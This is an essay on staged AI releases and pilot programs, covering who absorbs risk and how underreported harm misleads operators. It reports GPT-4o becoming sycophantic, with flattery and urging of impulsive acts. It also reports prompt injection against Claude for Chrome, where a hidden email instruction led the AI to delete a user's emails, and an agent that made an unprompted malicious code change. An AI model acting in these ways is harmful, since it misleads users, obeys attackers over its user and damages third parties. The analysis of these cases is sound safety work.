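# Who bears the risk in staged AI deployments and pilot programs

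## How AI systems are released in stages, and who is exposed

In a staged deployment, the operator (the company or agency running the system) releases it to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to expand the release, change the system or stop. Software companies have worked this way for years, and AI developers do the same. Governments do something similar when they try a new service with invited users, or in one district, before offering it to everyone. This approach can reveal faults while few people can be harmed by them. But the people in the early stages are exposed to those faults first, and the operator decides whether to expand based on whatever it happens to learn from them.

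### Why operators release in stages

Testing before release misses some defects. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, explains that a test environment never quite matches the live one and that tests rarely cover every situation that arises in live use. In Google's experience, changes to code or settings trigger most incidents. Releasing a change everywhere at once also spreads any defect in it everywhere.

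In the chapter's example, a new version of a service fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If the operator sends it only 5% of traffic, it fails 1% of all requests (0.05 × 0.20) instead of 20%, and the operator can still spot the defect and go back to the old version.

Out of a million requests, a staged release to 5% produces 10,000 failures, where a full release would have produced 200,000. But the 50,000 requests in the first group still fail one time in five, just as they would have in a full release. Staging therefore reduces the number of people harmed without reducing the chance of harm for somebody in the first group. Google counts failures against an "error budget", the amount of failure that a service's owners allow themselves, and what counts for that budget is the 1% failure rate across all requests.

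AI developers have a further reason to release in stages, because they can take back a model only while they keep it on their own servers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, suggests starting with a small, selected set of customers who reach the model over the internet. The developer can then update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. It also has longer to watch for problems, and any flaw it misses does less damage. Phased access is also among the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

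In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it and outside partners studied possible harms (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). When it released the largest version, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far and presented the staged release as a test case for developers of later models.

Staged releases do not always go as planned. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

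### The usual sequence

The details vary by operator, but an AI system usually moves from internal use to invited testers, then to a limited pilot or beta, then to a percentage of users, and finally to general release.

Internal use comes first because staff are close at hand and can describe a fault precisely. According to *Canary Release* (2014), Facebook showed new versions to its own employees first, with every new feature switched on. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that AI companies often stage their external releases, but that outsiders can't tell whether they also stage internal use, where the users may include contractors and other AI systems.

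The next stage is testing by invited users. Under the UK government's guidance, *How the beta phase works*, departments open a new online service to a limited number of invited people, which is called a private beta. They then pass an assessment before opening a public beta to anyone who needs the service. The Australian counterpart, *Beta stage*, explains that inviting testers lets the department control who tests the service, limit the number of transactions and get quick feedback. In a percentage rollout, the operator moves a rising share of users onto the new version until it reaches everyone, which is general release.

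An operator can complete these stages in days or take months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fast release. For an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, the company ran automated tests, had internal experts try the model by hand, checked its safety, and gave the update to a small number of users. It then released the update to everyone on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began a full rollback on Monday, April 28.

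Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prisons, probation and parole in the United States, is at the slow end of staged release. One of its tools transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise and turns the transcripts into notes. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes four phases for releasing it. In the first, one or two officers use the tool with Recidiviz staff present, for at most 20 meetings a week, and trained reviewers read every output within two business days. The cap then rises to 50 meetings a week and later to 200. By the third phase, up to ten officers use the tool on their full caseloads, and reviewers read a tenth of the outputs plus any that are flagged. The fourth phase has no cap. The tool moves up a phase only if its error rates are below a threshold, which gets stricter each time, and it returns to an earlier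 phase if there is a sustained spike in errors.

### Pilot, beta, A/B test and canary release

People in the industry use these four terms loosely. For the people affected, the technical definitions matter less than whether they know they are included and whether they can leave.

| Form | What the operator does | Do people know? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | Gives an early version to people who know they are testing it | Yes | Usually, by going back to the old version |
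| Pilot | Lets a system act on real cases for a limited group, place or period | Sometimes | Depends on how much they need the service |
| A/B test | Shows each of two versions to a randomly chosen share of users and compares the results | Seldom | Only by giving up the service |
| Canary release | Silently gives a small share of users the new version before the rest | Seldom | Only by giving up the service |

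The canary release is named after the caged birds that miners carried underground because gas would overcome the birds first. According to TechTarget's *canary testing*, users in a canary release usually don't know they are receiving new code.

Engineers disagree about whether a canary release differs from an A/B test. Google treats the two as effectively the same process, since both compare a group on the new version with a group on the old. *Canary Release* favors keeping them separate, since a canary release is used to find breakage and should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test is used to measure which version does better and may need days to gather enough data. The distinction matters much less to users than to engineers, because in either case the operator has picked the users without asking them.

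A "test" can involve a system that has already left the laboratory. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes A/B testing as evaluation after deployment, which seems right because any failures affect real people. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update behind the GPT-4o episode. Afterward, it said it would announce even subtle updates and, in some cases, add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

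Under the UK guidance, departments should keep the old service running until its replacement is fully live, so a person who finds the beta broken can go back. Pilots are harder to classify than betas, because the word covers both a call for volunteers and a decision to move every benefit claimant in a district onto a new system. Someone who cannot leave a pilot without losing something they need, such as a payment or a course of treatment, is a captive participant. Sending that person a letter informs them about the pilot but does not make them any freer to leave it.

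### Users, decision subjects and bystanders

Answering either question requires knowing who is in the pilot, which often isn't obvious. A system can harm people in three positions.

A user works with the system directly, such as someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor. A decision subject is someone the system helps make a decision about, and they may never use it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg, and the patient's pain eases. The doctor is the user and the patient is the decision subject. The example also separates the output (the recommendation) from the decision (the prescription) and the outcome (less pain).

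A bystander, such as a pedestrian crossing the road in front of a driverless car, is neither a user nor a decision subject, but the system can still harm them. Design researchers have an older and broader term, "indirect stakeholders", for people who are affected by a system but don't interact with it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses that term and asks whether everyone becomes a stakeholder once a system is public-facing. The concern is greater with AI agents, which send messages and make purchases as well as answer questions.

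Operators tend to recruit and count users, so the reported size of a pilot can understate how many people it affects. Recidiviz's testers are officers, and Inagaki puts a typical caseload at 80 to 100 people or more, so ten officers using the tool on full caseloads expose at least 800 people under supervision to its errors. Recidiviz's worst grade of error includes a note recording that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. Inagaki acknowledges that a bad note can affect a person's housing, place on a programme or liberty.

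Officers and Recidiviz's own reviewers check the notes in this scheme, but the people described in them do not. A strength of the design is that reviewers read every output in the first two phases, so they can find errors that nobody has complained about. However, they grade only the notes, so a tool can pass every gate on the quality of its outputs without anyone following up the outcomes, such as whether a person lost a place on a programme because of a missed error.

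Professionals who worry about an AI tool's flaws may be slow to adopt it, which can protect the people they serve. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), participants from fields including law and medicine worried that a tool might overlook a circumstance that a human would catch, or bring stereotypes into a decision. The protection depends on professionals noticing a problem, and the same research found that employers' interest in cutting costs can weigh heavily in the choice to adopt.

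### What it means to absorb risk

Absorbing a risk means bearing a possible loss that nobody has promised to make good. A person who goes through a pilot unharmed has still absorbed the risk if nobody had promised to remedy any harm.

Who bears a loss depends on whether someone promised beforehand to cover it. If an employee trying out a new tool at work loses an afternoon to a crash, the employer still pays for the afternoon and so bears the loss. A parolee whom officials move to stricter supervision because of a false note has no such protection unless someone arranged it beforehand. Without that arrangement, the parolee might sue and win, but no one has committed to pay.

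Operators often cite rollback, which returns users to the old version, as the safeguard. It works well for software, where staged release developed around small losses, such as a failed web request that delays someone by a few seconds. Rollback repairs the service but doesn't undo what the service has already caused. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return everyone to the earlier GPT-4o, and doing so could not help any user who had already acted on an impulse the model encouraged.

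### Exit and voice

An operator can learn that a pilot is going badly when people leave it or complain to get it improved. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to a declining service "exit" and "voice" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit shows the provider that something is wrong, but voice is more informative because it comes with reasons.

Leaving a service and complaining about it can interact in ways that hurt the provider. Hirschman's example was a public school in decline. When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people best able to say what had gone wrong.

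During a rollout, operators mostly watch for signs that users are leaving or complaining. In its small-scale tests, OpenAI looks at usage patterns, which would show users leaving, and at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which give users a very brief way to approve or complain. Both looked fine for the GPT-4o update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Those users were free to leave or complain, but the model's flattery gave them little reason to do either. This fits the remark by Raman and colleagues that incident reporting depends on people recognising a harm at the time.

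Captive participants, by contrast, may know that something is wrong. Suppose an agency runs two pilots of a system that helps set benefit payments. The system makes no mistakes in the first pilot, but in the second it underpays a tenth of the claimants, who cannot get the money elsewhere and have no way to complain to the agency. If the agency tracks only departures and complaints, its records of the two pilots will be identical, and it will have the same grounds for expanding both. In less extreme cases, how misleading such records are depends on how many people are harmed and how likely each of them is to report it.

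Decision subjects and bystanders can be missing from the record even when they are not captive. The patient in the penicillin example may not know that software suggested the dose, and would complain to the doctor rather than the developer anyway. The pedestrian has no account to close or feedback button to press.

Hirschman expected people with nowhere else to go to have the most reason to make themselves heard, so a provider may hear more from them. A pilot whose participants cannot leave could therefore, in principle, give the people running it the most information. But the participants would have to know that the AI system was involved, have someone to tell, and be able to speak without risking whatever keeps them in the pilot.

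## The argument that unreported harm misleads a pilot

Hirschman expected people who cannot leave a service to complain more. The argument that pilots mislead their operators rests on the opposite expectation, that the people operators put into pilots tend to keep quiet about harm. An operator that waits to hear from them will then think its system safer than it is. The argument has four premises:

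1. Operators place pilots on people who are cheap to reach and cannot easily refuse.
2. Those people report less of the harm they suffer than other people would.
3. Operators judge safety by the reports they receive and by how many people leave.
4. Nothing else in the pilot makes up the difference.

If all four hold, the operator's measured harm rate (the share of exposed people who suffer a given harm) is too low, and the operator expands the release based on that rate.

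Incomplete reporting makes a count of harms too low, so willing volunteers who never complain would mislead an operator as badly as captive participants would. The first two premises explain why the gap between reported and actual harm should be especially wide in pilots, and why an operator can't correct its count by using the complaint rate of its ordinary customers. The conclusion depends more heavily on the last two premises, because an operator that checks what happened to every participant doesn't need them to complain.

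The fourth premise can hold even when other evidence exists, if the operator gives that evidence too little weight. OpenAI underweighted its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update and later described the launch as the wrong call.

### From harms to reports

Four quantities determine how many reports an operator should expect:

**expected reports = people exposed × harm rate × chance of noticing × reporting probability**

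The chance of noticing is the chance that a person who suffers the harm recognises it. The reporting probability is the chance that someone who has noticed a harm reports it where the operator will see it. The operator knows how many people it has exposed and can count the reports, but dividing the reports by the people exposed only estimates the harm rate multiplied by both chances. The operator cannot separate these three factors using the count alone. It should expect one report from 5,000 people if the system harms one person in 5,000 and everyone harmed reports it, but also if the system harms one person in 500 and a tenth of those harmed report it.

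Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find the same problem in public databases of AI incidents. A rising incident count may reflect more press attention, wider use of AI or more harm per use.

Cities have this problem with residents' reports of fallen trees and broken streets. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that a city which ignores duplicate reports can't tell a neighbourhood with few problems from one where few people report them. In their method, the first report establishes that a tree is down, and how quickly other people report the same tree shows how readily that neighbourhood reports problems. But many people walk past a fallen tree, while only one person may notice an underpaid benefit, so few pilots will produce duplicates.

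The way a pilot collects reports of harm can greatly change how much harm it finds. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* compares two counts of headaches after vaccination, each totaling 95. One came from passive reporting, in which officials wait for reports to arrive, and covered 665,000 people, or about one headache per 7,000. The other came from active follow-up of 526 military personnel, a rate of 18%. The groups may have differed in other ways, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

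### A pilot of 5,000 people

Suppose an agency tries a system on 5,000 people, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of being seriously harmed. On average, the system harms ten people. If everyone who is harmed notices and has a 10% chance of reporting it, the agency should expect one report. Each participant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of both being harmed and reporting it, so the chance of no reports is (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or about 37%. If the reporting probability is 50%, the agency should expect five reports, and the chance of none is under 1%.

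The agency might expand the pilot even if it has received some reports of harm. Suppose it will accept a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 and adopts a stopping rule, fixed in advance, that halts the pilot if there are five or more reports. The true harm rate is twice that limit, so the rule should halt this pilot.

| Reporting probability | Expected reports | Chance of no reports | Chance that the pilot passes |
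|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 37% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.7% | 44% |
| 100% | 10 | Under 0.01% | 3% |

With full reporting the rule works well. At 10% it almost never stops the pilot, even though nobody has broken it or hidden anything.

If the agency receives the one report it should expect and assumes that no one else was harmed, it will estimate the harm rate at 1 in 5,000. When it extends the system to a million people, it will expect 200 of them to be harmed, but the actual number will be about 2,000. The agency may not discover the mistake from later reports either. If 10% of those harmed still report it, the agency will receive about 200 reports, which matches its forecast.

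A 10% reporting rate is not an especially pessimistic assumption. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies, found that a median of 94% of reactions never reached the official reporting systems. The example is more optimistic in assuming that everyone who is harmed notices. A person whom a system wrongly ranks low for housing may see only a long wait. If only half of those harmed notice, the agency should expect half a report on average, and the chance of receiving none rises to 61%.

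### The rule of three

If an event has happened to none of n people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. At that rate, a clean record would have only about a 5% chance of occurring. If each person has a chance p of suffering the event, the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3. The approximation works well for samples of more than about 30. An operator that wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6.

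For a clean record among 5,000 people, the bound is 3/5,000, or 1 in 1,667. But the rule assumes the event did not happen, and an operator that relies on complaints knows only that nobody reported it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine the results of medical studies, advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long.

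To correct the rule, note that when nobody reports anything, 3/n is a limit on how often people suffer the harm and report it. If everyone notices, that is the harm rate times the reporting probability. Dividing by the reporting probability gives a limit on the harm rate itself:

**upper bound on the harm rate ≈ 3/(n × reporting probability)**

If some people fail to notice the harm, the denominator must also be multiplied by the chance of noticing. In the example, a 10% chance of reporting makes the bound 3/500, or about 1 in 167. The agency would have ruled out the true rate of 1 in 500 if it had used the uncorrected bound, but the corrected bound allows that rate. Getting no reports from 5,000 people who each have a 10% chance of reporting harm provides about as much evidence as getting none from 500 people who would all report it.

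A lack of complaints is also weaker evidence than explicit reports of no harm. *Missing data as data* observes that if 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, we can be more confident that there were none than if only 10% do. Those people have answered a question, while a pilot participant who has sent no complaint may not know that anyone is asking about harm.

An operator can make up for low reporting by running a larger pilot, but this exposes more people to the risk. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 500 from an absence of reports alone, the operator needs 1,500 participants if everyone harmed would report it and 15,000 if only a tenth would. If the rate is 1 in 500, the smaller pilot harms about three people and the larger one about 30.

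Vets face a similar problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of a disease and the available tests miss some infected animals. The usual method, described in a review by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), is to suppose that the infection is present at some low level, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely testing would be to find it. Officials declare the country free only if the testing would have been very unlikely to miss it. In the 5,000-person pilot, with a design prevalence of 1 in 500, complaints would reveal the harm 99% of the time if half of those harmed reported it, but only 63% of the time if 10% did, which a vet would not accept. The vets' method puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety, whereas an operator that expands unless it hears complaints puts it on the people harmed.

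All of this requires a reporting probability, which the operator may barely know. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, the bound for a silent pilot of 5,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 17 to 1 in 1,667. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. Drug regulators are stricter. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise companies in their guidance not to use the rate of spontaneous reports to state how common a side effect is. If a side effect never appeared in the trials, companies apply the rule of three to the number of trial patients, although this can overstate how common it is.

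### When the pilot group suffers more harm

An operator can undercount the harm in a pilot and still correctly predict the rate of harm among later users, because pilot participants may be harmed more often than later users. Suppose a system harms 1 in 250 pilot participants, and half of those harmed report it. The operator therefore sees a rate of 1 in 500. If the system then harms 1 in 500 later users, the operator's forecast is correct because the higher rate of harm in the pilot offset the underreporting.

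Differences of this kind are plausible. Raman and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition consistently does worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A transcription tool piloted with many such speakers would probably make more errors in the pilot than in a wider release.

The two effects would cancel exactly only by luck. At 10% reporting, the pilot group would have to suffer ten times as much harm as later users. If the difference in harm outweighs the underreporting, the bias reverses and the system looks more dangerous for later users than it is. Even an exact cancellation corrects only the forecast for later users, and the operator in the example has still missed half the harm it did to the pilot group.

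Reports can sometimes reveal that one group is harmed more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. If a group makes up 10% of the people exposed and files 17.5% of the reports, it files 1.75 times its share. Some of the excess may come from its members reporting more readily. If the operator is confident that they file at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, it can infer that the group's harm rate is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75/1.25). When applied to vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to fare worse.

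This comparison is much better at detecting harm than at ruling it out. A group that reports reluctantly but still files more than its share of reports is almost certainly suffering more harm. If such a group files few reports, the operator learns very little about whether it is safe.

### Comparing two versions

An A/B test can identify the more harmful of two versions even when most people who are harmed don't report it. Suppose 50,000 people use each version, the old one harms 50 of them and the new one harms 100, and 10% of those harmed in each group report it. The operator should expect 5 reports about the old version and 10 about the new. Both counts are far too low, but the new version still looks twice as harmful because the reporting rate is the same in both groups. Equal reporting rates are a reasonable assumption at the start, since random assignment spreads the people who are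 likely to report harm evenly across the two groups.

Unreported harm still makes the comparison less precise. If the better version is expected to produce 5 reports and the worse one 10, the worse version will produce no more reports than the better one about one time in eight, by chance. If everyone reported, that would almost never happen. The comparison also can't establish whether either version is safe enough to release, since that depends on the harm rate itself.

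Mistaken reports can also distort the ratio. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on confirming that a parasite is gone, adds expected false positives to expected true ones, and the calculation for a pilot should do the same. Serious harm is rare, so nearly everyone in a pilot is unharmed and could make a mistaken report. If 1 in 5,000 unharmed users blames the system for something it didn't do, each version in the example gains about ten reports. The expected counts become 15 and 20, so the new version looks only a third worse than the old one.

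In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) simulated vaccine studies of 10,000 people using imperfect tests. When the tests missed the same share of infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and produced no false positives, the median error in the comparison was between 1% and 3%. In every scenario where the tests gave false positives for 1% of uninfected people, the vaccine looked less effective than it was. The median error reached 38% in the worst of these, where the tests also missed a larger share of infections in unvaccinated people than in vaccinated ones.

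The problem is more serious when a version changes what people notice or report. Eusebi and colleagues point out that vaccinated people who fall ill may have milder symptoms and be less likely to seek care, which would hide some of their infections from a study. An AI system could have a similar effect. If the new version in the A/B example harms twice as many people but only 4% of them report it, the operator should expect 5 reports about the old version and 4 about the new one, and would probably choose the more harmful version.

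Something like this happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used the same kind of feedback to test it. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the training encouraged answers that would also do well in the test. Random assignment did not protect against this, because users in the test group liked the fault.

Users did complain after the full release. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI noticed the fault because enough people shared the same problem, which seemed to affect everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. A fault that harmed a small share of users, or that made for dull posts, might not have surfaced this way.

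An operator can also compare reports across periods. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute counts because a stable reporting bias cancels out. But in a staged deployment, the people change from one stage to the next, and so may the probability that they report harm. Suppose the harm rate stays at 1 in 500 while reporting rises from 10% to 20%, because the release has reached people who have less to lose by complaining. Reports per person will double, and the operator may conclude that its system has become more dangerous.

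### Serious harms and close attention

People may report serious harms more readily than small ones, which would protect an operator from the worst mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that residents reported hazards at substantially higher rates than other street problems. *Factors associated with serious adverse event following immunization* describes a similar pattern for vaccines, where sore arms and mild fevers often go unreported.

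Suppose the 5,000-person pilot causes 100 small harms, of which people report 2%, and 10 serious ones, of which they report half. The operator should expect two reports of small harms and five of serious ones. It would badly underestimate the small harms but very probably hear about some of the serious ones. The operator cannot rely on this, however, because *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* found that even serious reactions had a median under-reporting rate of 95% in hospital studies.

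Serious harm can also be hard to see. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that its sources are more likely to capture sudden, alarming events than harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. A child affected this way may have nothing to report on any particular day. Every incident reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so none comes with a child's own account. A short pilot could miss slow harms even if everyone reported everything they noticed, because it might end before anyone noticed them.

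Some pilots attract more reports than ordinary use does. In China's Zhejiang province, routine surveillance of a new polio vaccine recorded 3.96 adverse events (unwanted symptoms, whatever their cause) per 10,000 doses. Two earlier pilot studies had found 16.89 through passive reporting and 246.43 through active follow-up. *A Comparison with Adverse Events Following Immunization Associated with Sabin-Strains and Salk-Strains* suggests that the pilots recorded more because researchers monitored them more closely and because a new vaccine draws public concern, which makes people more willing to report. An operator comparing these figures could easily think that the vaccine had become safer after the pilots, when people were probably just monitoring it less closely. The second and fourth premises are weakest in pilots like these, where staff are looking for harm.

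The third premise fails when an operator measures outcomes directly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early analysis that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. A crash usually leaves evidence whether or not a passenger complains, and the mileage lets analysts calculate a crash rate instead of only counting incidents. Lin and colleagues caution that severe crashes are so rare that a convincing comparison needs hundreds of millions of miles, and that the company with the best data has an interest in the result. Many pilots have no equivalent of a crash record. If a benefits system underpays a claimant who then falls behind on rent, the system's logs may show only that a payment went through.

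## Who is put first

The underpaid claimant fits the first premise well. The agency already has the claimant's details, so it can start a pilot at little cost, and the claimant needs the money too much to refuse. By contrast, the first people to try consumer AI agents usually choose to sign up. Some companies start with paying subscribers, who may join a waitlist. A company can easily reach subscribers through their existing accounts, but it loses $2,400 a year when one who pays $200 a month leaves.

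### Paying subscribers

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. Anthropic's staff used early versions first, for work such as scheduling meetings and handling expense reports. On August 26, 2025, the company announced a pilot with 1,000 outside users, all subscribers to its Max plan. The plan cost $100 to $200 a month, according to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*.

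*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic's launch announcement, says the company wanted outside users because its staff could not reproduce the range of sites people visit and requests they make, and because attackers keep devising new tricks. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, a malicious email claimed that messages needed deleting for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation.

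In the company's published tests, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its safety measures and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the new measures cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in a mode in which Claude asks for fewer confirmations, so the success rates were probably lower for people who kept the usual confirmations on.

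The first 1,000 users therefore received a tool that still failed to stop about one attack in nine in Anthropic's own tests. Unlike people in a silent canary release, they could read that figure before they joined. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks, but two days earlier he had predicted that nobody could build such a browser extension safely.

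Anthropic also sought testers whom an error would hurt least, which is close to the reverse of the first premise. It asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, blocked Claude from financial websites, and advised against using the extension on sites with legal or medical information. This screening protects the testers but makes the pilot less informative. If later users include people with sensitive accounts, the results of a pilot that excluded such people will understate the harm, even if every tester reported everything.

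When Anthropic introduced a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, it opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. By then it had trained Claude on simulated web pages containing hidden instructions and rewarded it for refusing to follow them. It had also improved its classifiers, programs that scan incoming content for such instructions, and its security researchers had kept looking for new attacks.

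Anthropic compared the old and new versions using an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the original safeguards, and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the new ones. Most of the improvement came from the new safeguards, since attacks still succeeded 7.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the original ones.

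If every attack has the same independent chance of success, a user who meets ten of them has about a 68% chance of falling victim at least once at the old rate and about a 13% chance at the new one. Anthropic calls even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. The tests don't measure how many attacks a real user will meet, but they also don't depend on anyone's complaints. Anthropic says the improvements informed its decision to expand, so the third premise, that operators judge safety by reports and departures, describes this release poorly.

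OpenAI followed a similar order with Dots, its agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the access a user grants.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to Dots |
|---|---|
| September 29 | Adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK |
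| November | A selection of Plus subscribers |
| December 2 | Plus subscribers worldwide, and users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |

OpenAI phased in the first stage, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Dent (2026) reported the second stage in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, and OpenAI announced the third in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Pro costs at least $100 a month and Plus costs $20, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

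OpenAI has given two reasons for starting with Pro. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that Dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help both OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described Pro users as "eager early adopters" who had helped it make Dots more reliable. OpenAI also attributed the wider release to efficiency gains. On harder everyday tasks, its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra, which powered Dots at launch.

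Because cost played such a large part in the timing, the expansion date is little guide to how much safety evidence OpenAI had collected by then. A high price can both ration a scarce service and select willing testers. Ortiz attributes the European delay to the extra time that regulatory approvals took. Europeans on personal plans therefore joined about nine weeks after subscribers elsewhere began trying Dots.

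Business customers are instead going from more choice to less. In September, Dots were off by default for companies on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI's December announcement describes them as on by default, while Ortiz says the change takes effect after a free trial ends on January 13. Employees may then have access to an agent that nobody at their company asked for. The earliest business users therefore chose the risk more clearly than later ones will.

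### A free agent for millions

Meta released its agent, Muse, to a far larger first group. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (ABC News, 2026) reported the launch on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States only. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set Muse up, and a quarter of them used it every day.

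Not everyone who sets up an agent relies on it. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, in The Information, cites internal figures showing that just over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one prompt a few weeks after launch. Even that is 3,000 times the size of Anthropic's first group. Meta limited the release by age and country, but a first stage with millions of people does little to limit how many are harmed.

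Anthropic's pilot has the opposite weakness, because it was too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of its 1,000 testers had been harmed, the rule of three would have ruled out only harm rates above about 1 in 333. At that rate, an agent with 10 million users would harm about 30,000 of them. A pilot of 1,000 can find common faults, but an operator would need other evidence before offering the same agent to millions.

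Muse users can have a lot of money at stake, since shopping is the most common use and the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits because, Zuckerberg said, people were buying more than either company had expected. Recidiviz, by contrast, lifts its weekly caps on meetings when error rates are low enough, though the credit limits may have had nothing to do with safety.

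Muse is free for most people, so its first users need not be well off. But they could decline it by not setting it up, and Meta has reason to care about losing them because its apps, Zuckerberg said, bring in several hundred dollars a year for each American user. Muse therefore fits the first premise only slightly better than Dots does.

Agents can also affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that in July 2026 an agent created a malicious code change on a real public software project, under test conditions unlike those of a public release. The institute said the wider set of incidents in its testing had involved real people and organisations, though it knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

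### Small countries and poorer ones

Two older cases fit the premise better, though neither involved an AI agent. In October 2017 Facebook began testing a split news feed in six countries, which Vanian (2018) lists as Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. According to Gizmodo, the main feed kept posts from friends and family, while nearly all posts from publishers and other pages moved to a second feed unless someone had paid to promote them. A publisher that relied on unpaid posts to reach readers could lose much of its audience without having agreed to the test.

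Ingram (2018), in *Facebook ends test that split News Feed in two in six countries*, wrote that the test "roiled" the way people in those countries got their news. Facebook ended it on March 1, 2018. In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Adam Mosseri (2018), Facebook's head of News Feed, explained that people surveyed were less satisfied with what they saw and did not feel more connected to friends and family. He also acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to reach and that the company had not explained it clearly.

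Mosseri gave no reason for choosing those six countries, though there may have been a technical one. A publisher's reach depends on what all its readers see, so testing on scattered individuals would reveal little about the effect on publishers, and using a small country limits the number of people affected. But Mosseri said that Facebook was changing how it decides where to test, which suggests that the company saw something wrong with the choice.

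The outcome counts against the rest of the argument. Facebook asked people what they thought instead of waiting for them to leave, and their answers helped end the test. But satisfaction surveys would have been less useful for finding people who had missed an important public notice, since they might not have known it existed.

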